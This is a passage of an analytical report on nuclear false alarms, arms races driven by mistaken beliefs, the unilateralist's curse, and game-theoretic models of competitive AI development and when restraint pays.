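Russia had a similar alarm on 25 January 1995, after Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crew. Relations with the United States were good at the time, but President Boris Yeltsin's aides still activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. The rocket then came down in the Arctic, well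 away from Russia. Specialists disagree about how close Yeltsin came to ordering a launch.

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In calm times, when the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real, and the operators are right to doubt it. On a day in a crisis when the chance of attack is 1%, the same alarm is 91% likely to be real. The alarms of 1979 and 1995 came in calmer times, so they are weak evidence of what would have happened if the same errors had occurred during the Cuban missile crisis.

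In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied American nuclear accidents to test two theories. One holds that good organisations can run dangerous systems almost without accidents by using backups, strict training and lessons from past errors. The other, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose many parts interact quickly and in ways that nobody foresees.

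Sagan found that the record fitted Perrow's theory better. In October 1962, for example, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Backups could also add to the danger. The air force kept a bomber flying over a radar station in Greenland to confirm that the Soviets had not destroyed it. In January 1968, one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the station with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one of the bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, it might have looked like the attack the bomber was there to detect.

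### Is the peace worth the risk?

Even a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up to a large one if it continues for long enough. If the chance is *p* each year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% |

The risk of nuclear war changes from year to year, and a few crises may account for most of it. If the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962 was 20%, those two weeks carried about as much risk as 22 years at 1% a year.

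The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought the yearly chance of war was close to zero. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981), he argued that leaders start conventional wars because they can hope to win with tolerable losses, and that nuclear weapons take away this hope. Leaders can see without precise calculation that losing even a few cities would outweigh any gain. His best evidence is that nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a large war against each other, though great powers fought two world wars in the half-century before they had nuclear weapons.

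Sagan replied, in his 1995 book with Waltz, that military organisations control the weapons day to day, and that their routines and narrow interests can lead to accidents no leader wants. Waltz makes the stronger case about deliberate attacks and Sagan about inadvertent ones. The long peace may also have other causes, such as memories of the world wars. Powell quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who pointed out that confidence in deterrence rests mostly on the years after 1962, when the superpowers had already learned each other's limits in crises over Berlin and Cuba.

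Schram (2025) argues in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that nuclear powers have stayed at peace with each other because they fear that any conventional war between them could escalate by accident. In his model, longer wars are more dangerous. If the risk of nuclear escalation is 1% a month, a war between evenly matched armies that lasts ten months on average has a 10% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with 2% for a lopsided war that lasts two months. A state that fears escalation can therefore strike harder to finish the war quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully.

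Whether the bargain is a good one depends heavily on the yearly risk of nuclear war. Suppose that without nuclear weapons, the great powers would fight a war every 35 years that killed 70 million people, roughly the toll of the Second World War. That averages 2 million deaths a year. If a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, then even if nuclear weapons prevent all the conventional wars, they save lives on average only if the yearly chance of nuclear war is below 0.1%. At 1% a year, they would kill on average ten times as many people as they save.

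We cannot tell from the historical record which of these two rates is right. The world has had rival nuclear powers for 77 years, since the first Soviet test in 1949. The chance of getting through that period without a nuclear war is 93% if the yearly risk is 0.1%, and 46% if it is 1%. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should still think there is about a one-in-three chance that the higher one is right. The record is much stronger evidence against a risk of 5% a year, since the chance of surviving 77 years at that rate is only 2%. Schelling similarly argued that a government that provokes a crisis and gets away with it has learned very little about whether doing so is safe, like a person who survives one round of Russian roulette.

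Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. A study at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory considered four approaches: historical case studies, expert judgement, the theory of complex systems, and probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear reactors. A risk assessment breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every ten years, one in ten of them convinces a leader that an attack is under way, and one in ten of those leaders orders a launch. The yearly risk is then 0.1%. If the last two chances are each one in three, it is 1.1%. No false alarm is known to have led a leader to order a launch, so the record is almost no help in choosing between these guesses.

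## How false beliefs and over-optimism start or speed up races

A state can enter a race because it is wrong about its rival, even if it reasons well from what it believes. Suppose a government sees a 20% chance that an enemy is secretly building a new weapon. A crash programme to get the weapon first would cost 10 units, and letting the enemy win would mean a loss of 100. Waiting has an expected loss of 20, so the government starts the programme, even though there is an 80% chance that the enemy has no such project. If the government could learn the truth first, it would start the programme only if the enemy was building the weapon, which would reduce the average cost to 2. Reliable intelligence would therefore be worth up to 8 units, nearly as much as the programme costs.

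Secrecy makes that intelligence hard to get. An enemy would hide a weapons programme, so finding no trace of one is only weak evidence that none exists. An enemy that has no programme cannot easily prove it, and may prefer to let its rivals fear that it has one.

### The race against a German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb led scientists in Britain and the United States to press for one of their own. In June 1942 Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were due. The historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* (2015) that Compton had no access to intelligence on German work. He assumed that German scientists were as able as American ones and had reached the same conclusions.

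The Germans knew that a bomb was possible, but they thought it would be harder to build than the Americans did. Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl explain in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) that Hitler's armaments chief and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too late to affect the war. Germany continued with small-scale reactor research.

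The Germans were wrong about their rivals too. TIME reported that Samuel Goudsmit, who had led the Allied scientific mission to Germany, told the US Senate after the war that leading German physicists had thought atomic weapons were "a hundred years away" and the Allies even further from success. Wellerstein (2013) writes in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the Americans had kept their project secret mainly to stop Germany from learning of it. The German mistake probably slowed the race, since Germany might have tried harder to build a bomb if it had feared an American one.

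By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not rely on this conclusion. He wrote in January 1944 that reports of German uranium supplies and early German interest "must be explained away" first.

Groves's caution made sense up to a point. In the example above, the crash programme is worth running as long as the chance of an enemy programme is above 10%. If a search that would miss a real programme half the time finds nothing, that chance falls from 20% to 11%, so the government should continue its own programme. A second independent search that finds nothing lowers the chance to 6%, and the government should stop. But if the loss from an enemy victory were 1,000 instead of 100, it should continue until five searches had found nothing. Wellerstein similarly says that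 Groves found a German bomb so unacceptable that the slightest possibility of one could justify almost anything.

In late November 1944 Goudsmit concluded from captured documents and laboratories, and from tests of river water, that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. The American project continued, and in August 1945 the United States used two atomic bombs against Japan, which had none.

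Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project because the German threat had gone, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that the most common reason others gave for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers, and most were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues could not learn from his example.

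A false belief better explains why the Manhattan Project started than why it continued. Belfield and Ruhl think the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. They argue that better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union would have taken longer to build its own without American secrets to steal. But better intelligence had arrived by the end of 1944, and it made almost no difference to the project.

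### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and two months later it launched the first satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the CIA's first forecasts, in late 1957, were for 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, while the Air Force forecast 500.

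*Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a CIA history, compares later forecasts from February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Main forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts saw that the Soviets kept testing their first ICBM and reasonably inferred that they would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge and could not hold its fuel for long, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

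Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted this as fact. According to the Arms Control Association, when his son asked at the time why he was exaggerating, Khrushchev said the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. He was trying to deter the United States cheaply, but his claim also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles.

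Evidence against the missile gap was available before the agencies stopped believing in it. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, calculated that a large Soviet missile programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, yet by April 1960 nobody had found an operational launch site outside the test range. The Air Force replied that the searches must have missed the sites. The Soviet Union then shot down an American U-2 spy plane on its way to photograph suspected sites, which ended such flights over the country.

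Satellite photographs and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, settled most of the argument over how many missiles the Soviet Union had. In September 1961 the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, at a time when the United States had about 40 ICBMs. The Air Force still believed there were about 50 Soviet launchers, partly because it thought aggressive Soviet foreign policy pointed to a large force, though a government that was bluffing would also have acted aggressively.

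Belfield and Ruhl argue that the false alarm over a missile gap sped up the arrival of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. That is plausible, since John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. But the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the forecasts had proved wrong, so the mistake cannot explain the whole build-up.

### When the most optimistic actor decides

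A government's mistake about a rival can start a race between the two. When many actors can each take a dangerous step alone, one actor's mistake about the step itself may be enough for someone to take it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines this problem on the generous assumption that everyone wants what is best for the world.

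Suppose the step would do more harm than good, and each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If five actors are each independently wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With 20 actors it is 88%. The actor with the most optimistic error decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased and the average judgement may be very good.

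The result changes if the actors tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same reports. The table compares the five actors when their errors are independent, when they all share one judgement half the time, and when they always share it. The last column shows the chance of a wrong decision if they vote and abide by the outcome.

| Errors | At least one goes ahead | Majority votes to go ahead |
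|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% |
| Shared half the time | 25% | 5% |
| Always shared | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make a lone mistake less likely, but they make voting less useful. They can also be dangerous in themselves. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that if people are generally too optimistic, even a single actor may be likely to go ahead with something harmful. In the example, if optimism raised each actor's error rate to 60%, the majority would be wrong more often than not.

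Bostrom and his co-authors propose three remedies:

- **Share information.** The actors can pool their evidence and arguments, though they may still disagree, and sometimes the information itself is the danger.
- **Discount one's own optimism.** An actor who finds that others have held back should ask what they might know. In one version of the model, each of four actors should go ahead only if the step looks better than break-even by a full standard deviation of the error.
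- **Defer to the group.** Actors can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go if they cannot communicate. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the risks together.

The same arithmetic applies when any one actor can block something good. If five countries must all ratify a worthwhile treaty and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the treaty fails 41% of the time.

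One objection is that a rule against acting alone would have stopped some valuable dissent. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that the vote could include people affected by the decision, many of whom would have supported Ellsberg.

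The model assumes that the result is equally good or bad whoever acts, which fits a decision to publish a dangerous method better than it fits a race. The founders of an AI company may think it matters a great deal who builds the most powerful system. A race can also make a single error more harmful, because if one over-optimistic company goes ahead, the four that judged correctly may follow for fear of falling behind.

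### Why builders tend to think the technology is safe

Bostrom and colleagues mention another weakness of votes among the people able to build a technology. Anyone who decided early on that the technology was a bad idea probably never acquired the skills and equipment to build it, so the voters are the people who liked it from the start.

Suppose 100 engineers could work on a new technology. They fall into five equal groups, which put the chance of disaster at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, for an average of about 15%. If only those with an estimate below 10% take the job, the average inside the company is 3%, about a fifth of the average for all 100, even if every engineer is honest. Departures can have the same effect. When Rotblat left Los Alamos, the project lost the person most likely to argue for stopping.

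People who stay also have reasons to believe what suits them, because their income, status and sense of purpose depend on the work. Self-interest can bias beliefs about rivals as well as about safety. Compton's fear of Germany seems to have been sincere, but it also supported the faster American programme he wanted. In an August 1960 estimate of how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963, the Air Force, which would operate America's ICBMs, predicted 700, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted 200. Parkinson and Potter found that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes served the short-term interests of the individual services.

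The services' interests can explain why they disagreed, but not why even the lowest forecast was more than twice the true figure. All the services had relied on the same missile tests. British analysts with much the same evidence did better on Soviet ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

Some people who worry about AI still work at AI companies, even though they are less likely to do so. Researchers who were alarmed by the pace at OpenAI left to found Anthropic, which now builds some of the most capable models. People like them may think the technology is dangerous but still be optimistic that they can handle it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that confidence is justified, because people without it are less likely to start such a company.

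### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warn that describing AI development as a race may encourage companies and states to cut corners on safety, and may make conflict more likely. They accept that the language partly reflects real competition, but look for other ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation.

A trust dilemma shows most clearly how talk could cause a race. With the payoffs in the first table of this report, each side holds back if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. Suppose both sides' estimates start at 60%, and then speeches calling a race unavoidable lower one side's estimate to 45%. That side starts racing, the other sees it and follows, and both conclude that the speeches were right. In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both sides would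 race anyway. In a game of chicken, a side would have a reason to give way if it became convinced that its rival would race.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used talk of a race. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash effort to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025, after the US government published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, a participant at a conference in Shanghai said the plan had made life very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules. These examples show who benefits from talk of a race and how it might spread, but not how much faster anyone has moved because of it. They also don't independently support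 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, because the article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. The article also disputes that China is racing towards human-level AI.

Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who pointed out that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match something that does not exist. Software is much harder for inspectors to check than missiles, which they can count.

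But some rivals are real, and complacency can also do harm. The Soviet hydrogen bomb project was under way before Truman approved the American one. The missile gap was imaginary in 1961, but the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. By October 1963 it also had more than 100 working ICBM launchers. Belfield and Ruhl say that some crash programmes are justified. They wrote in 2022 that the United States need not panic about Chinese AI, because it and its allies dominated advanced chips and research. Chinese companies have since come within months of the American leaders, so anyone relying on that reassurance today would underestimate the competition.

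A government can guard against both errors by starting with work that it can stop, paying for good intelligence, and deciding in advance what evidence would make it stop. In some formal models, though, rivals take more risks once they can see each other's progress. A stopping rule would have helped the Manhattan Project in 1944. It had none, and by the time its leaders learned that Germany had no bomb, they had other reasons to finish their own.

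## What formal models say about a race to build AI

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first mathematical models of an AI race. In the model, the first team to build a powerful AI gains a great deal, precautions slow a team down, and a careless winner may cause a disaster for everyone. The idea that rivals may take more risks once they can see each other's progress comes from this model. Later models keep most of these assumptions but change others, and small changes can lead to a prediction of voluntary restraint instead of a reckless race.

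### A race in which precautions cost speed

Each team has a capability *x* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losing teams took.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

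Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only with a safety level below *s* − *d*. The second team's options are then worth:

- overtaking: almost *s* − *d*
- staying behind: *s* × (1 − *e*)

Staying behind is at least as good when *s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it chooses

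*s* = *d* / *e*

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by staying behind and could not get more by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team would get 0.25 by staying behind, but could get almost 0.3 by overtaking with a safety level just under 0.3. Doubling the lead to 0.4 cuts the risk to 20%, and lowering enmity to 0.2 instead eliminates it. But if neither team has a lead, even slight enmity drives safety to zero, because each team can win by being slightly less careful than the other.

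### More teams and more information

To find the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score whatever the value of *µ*, so capability matters more than recklessness when *µ* is large. They solved the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's.

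If teams know nothing, cutting safety by a small amount *c* raises a team's chance of winning by *c*/*µ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is *c* × *s* × *e*/*µ*. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if the team wins, which with *n* equal teams comes to *c*/*n*. The two balance when

*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

If each team knows only its own capability, the answer is

*s* = *x* / (1 + *e* × (*n* − 1))

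Both formulas are again capped at 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that follows from the model in each case.

| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

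In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. But when enmity and *µ* are both low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, this holds until *µ* reaches about 1.7. The body of the paper mentions this, but the abstract states without exception that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

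A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so the winner is a risk-taker only when every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind, however strong both are. As *µ* grows, close races and races among only weak teams both become rarer, but close races do so more slowly.

When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, or know everyone's, adding teams never lowers the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower it. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, because five teams are less likely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend merging teams in most cases. Lowering enmity or increasing *µ*, which gives capability a larger role, never raises the risk, whatever the teams know.

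I would not read the first column as practical advice, because a team can hardly avoid knowing how capable it is. The relevant comparison for policy is between the other two columns, and its result depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

### When luck plays a part

In this model the highest score always wins, so a tiny gain in speed can decide everything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. If one of two states has a score that is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is

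1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *k*))

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6 and 98% if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Luck also affects whether public information about capabilities makes a race safer. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, while those that are close drop their precautions. In a very decisive race, the second effect can outweigh the first, making public information more dangerous than private. In a less decisive race, closely matched states gain less from recklessness, and public information is safer. The switch comes at an *m* of 6 in the paper's main illustration.

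Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that *m* is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the path becomes clear. If so, openness about capabilities is most useful early on. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik, whose public launch in 1957 set off a space race. They illustrate the benefit of secrecy with South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to follow. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it and other explanations are easy to find. South Africa's neighbours, for example, may have been unable to build a bomb even if they had known.

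The paper also relaxes the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's carelessness counts as much as the winner's and enmity is at its maximum, two states that know nothing about their capabilities choose half the safety level they otherwise would (unless the cap applies). This is because each state's precautions slow it down as much as before but protect it only half as much.

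### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In both of these models, states choose their precautions once. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead lets two states wait and learn. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and a fixed chance of moving up in each period. It can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster.

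Safer technology makes the race safer if the states go on behaving as before, but a lower risk can also tempt them to use a version they would otherwise have left alone. In one example with fairly low enmity (0.3), one state is at level 2 and the other at level 1. If the most powerful version has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster each time, both states use it immediately. If the chance is above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both wait, and use only the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up.

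With the other numbers in that example, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% when both states wait. If a safety advance cuts the risk of the powerful version from 22% to 16%, both states use it, and the chance of disaster rises to about 17%. A much larger advance, which cut the risk to 2%, would lower the chance of disaster even though both states would use the powerful version.

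This is a real objection to assuming that any safety research helps, but it applies only where the danger deterred states from using the powerful version. If they would have used it anyway, making it safer reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this is more likely when enmity is high. The 4% also assumes that the states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals may fail to do.

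In the same model, a close race can be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, the laggard waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on an immature version because that is its only way to win, so the risk falls if it catches up. A larger lead may therefore either discourage a rival or make it desperate, which matters for policies meant to keep a rival behind, such as limits on chip exports.

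### When a shared loss drops out

A natural hope is that a bad enough disaster would deter everyone. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. Two players can each deploy a human-level AI, and the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *I* the cost of deploying, *π* the probability that the AI is safe, and *D* the loss that each player suffers if it is not. The payoffs are:

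- leading: *π* × *V* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*
- following: −(1 − *π*) × *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *π* × *V* − *I*. The disaster term, *D*, cancels out, so a player prefers leading whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the AI is 90% likely to be safe, a player loses 1 by deploying it, and each player loses 100 in a disaster. A player would rather lead than follow if the prize is worth more than 1.1, but deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With a prize of 5, a player can expect −6.5 from leading and −10 from following, while both players would get 0 if neither deployed.

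If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the region would stretch from 1.1 to 112. Tan correctly describes this as the region widening with the size of the catastrophe. The larger loss means more of the deployments aren't worth the risk, but it doesn't make anyone more willing to deploy, since the lower figure stays at 1.1.

The result depends on the disaster being exactly as likely whichever player moves. A player that holds back must expect its rival to deploy at the same moment with the same precautions. In the earlier condition for going ahead when rivals would restore part of the danger, this means that rivals restore all of it (*r* = 1). Now let *q*₁ be the probability of disaster if the player leads and *q*₀ the probability if it holds back. Leading is then better than holding back by

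(1 − *q*₁) × *V* − *I* − (*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *D*

With a prize of 5 and a 10% risk from leading, the first two terms come to 3.5. If the shared loss *D* is 100, the player should hold back if doing so lowers the probability of disaster by more than 3.5 percentage points. If *D* is 1,000, any reduction above 0.35 points is enough. A larger shared loss therefore strongly deters racing, unless holding back has no effect on the probability of disaster.

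Tan's model gives a reason to expect a difference, because *π* grows with the time spent on safety research, as 1 − exp(−*λ* × *t*). If *λ* is 0.1 a year, an AI deployed after 10 years has a 37% chance of causing a disaster, and one deployed after 12 years has a 30% chance. If one player's restraint led the other to take two more years, the risk would fall by seven percentage points. Tan would presumably reply that the race is already under way and the rival will not slow down. That is a fair assumption about a rival that is about to deploy, but it is much less convincing about one that is years away and hurrying mainly because it fears being overtaken.

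The loss can also give a player a reason to deploy. A player that thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's gains what Tan calls a "saviour premium", equal to *D* times the difference in *π*. With a *D* of 100 and a deployment cost of 1, a player that believes its AI is two percentage points safer expects a premium of 2, so it would deploy to stop its rival even if the AI were worth nothing to it. Both players may believe their own AI is safer, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

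Tan proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to give the follower a share of the prize. In the example above, the follower would need about 48% of it to bring deployment into line with the players' joint interest. Another is to make the leader put up a deposit that it forfeits if its AI is unsafe. The deposit would have to be twice one player's loss from the disaster, because the leader's choice harms both players. Tan accepts that nobody could put up that much for a global catastrophe, though smaller deposits would still discourage deployment.

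Tan also predicts that a limited accident would do little to slow the race, because it would change only the players' estimate of *D*. But an accident might also lower their estimate of *π*, which does affect the decision. If that estimate fell from 90% to 50%, the minimum prize that justifies leading would rise from 1.1 to 2. If the prize is enormous, this would slow the race only a little.

### When restraint is in a state's own interest

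*The Manhattan Trap* also assumes a winner-takes-all prize but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It addresses people who want the United States to race, and argues from their own assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved too fast for other states to catch up or step in. But developers would then have the least time to work out how to control it. A rival that saw such a project coming might attack it before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would hold enormous power over their own country. Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing alone, which makes the situation a trust dilemma.

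Their numerical example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the example as printed gives 2 to the state that holds back and 0 to the state that races. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts the text. If the 2 and the 0 are swapped, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least one-ninth (11%) likely to do the same.

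That threshold is so low because holding back alone is only 1 point worse than a mutual race. By the earlier formula, the threshold rises steeply if a state that holds back alone risks subjugation, unless a mutual race is about as bad. A mutual race might be that bad if it would probably end in war or loss of control, but Katzke and Futerman deliberately take no position on how likely loss of control is.

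The moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues shows where one game turns into another. Two states each choose whether to race or pause. The chance that the winner causes a disaster is 15% if it raced and zero if it paused. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *W* to its rival, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A disaster costs every state *C*. Technological uncertainty is measured by *σ*, and when it is small, a modest gain in speed nearly decides the race.

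Write *B* for 0.15/*σ*, the strategic value of the speed a state gains by racing, and *L* for the chance that its rival would win if both made the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

If the rival races, a state should pause only when

*C* ≥ (0.85 × *W* / 0.15) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1

For two equally capable states, these conditions give the following thresholds.

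| Assumptions | Both race if *C* is below | Trust dilemma if *C* is between | Both pause if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Half the winner's advantage (*W* = 0.5, *σ* = 0.1) | 0.3 | 0.3 and 3.9 | 3.9 |
| More uncertainty (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above that it is a trust dilemma, and the confidence a state needs in its rival falls quickly as *C* rises, from 79% when *C* is 2 to 31% when *C* is 4 and 3% when *C* is 8. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect verification could be enough, but only for governments that think losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good.

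States behave differently when they are unequal. Suppose one state would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. With the first row's assumptions and a *C* of 2, the stronger state pauses and the weaker one races, whatever the other does. Reassuring the weaker state that its rival will pause would therefore not be enough to stop it from racing, and an agreement would have to give it something in return for pausing.

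The model's version of a moratorium favors restraint, because a state that pauses can still win, and its AI is then perfectly safe. In practice, a pause might leave some danger, or might have to last so long that the state gave up any chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues also assume that each state chooses only once, so neither can respond if the other breaks its word.

### Firms that can respond to each other

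Two papers from 2026 add these responses. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the firms' top speed, whatever the firms do. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate *α* when it develops at top speed, and shrink at a smaller rate *β* when its rival does.

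If the risk above the safe level is a constant *h* a year, the outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If *h* is below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*), the firms race.
- If *h* is between that and (1 − *g*) × *α*, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both equilibria.
- If *h* is above (1 − *g*) × *α*, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

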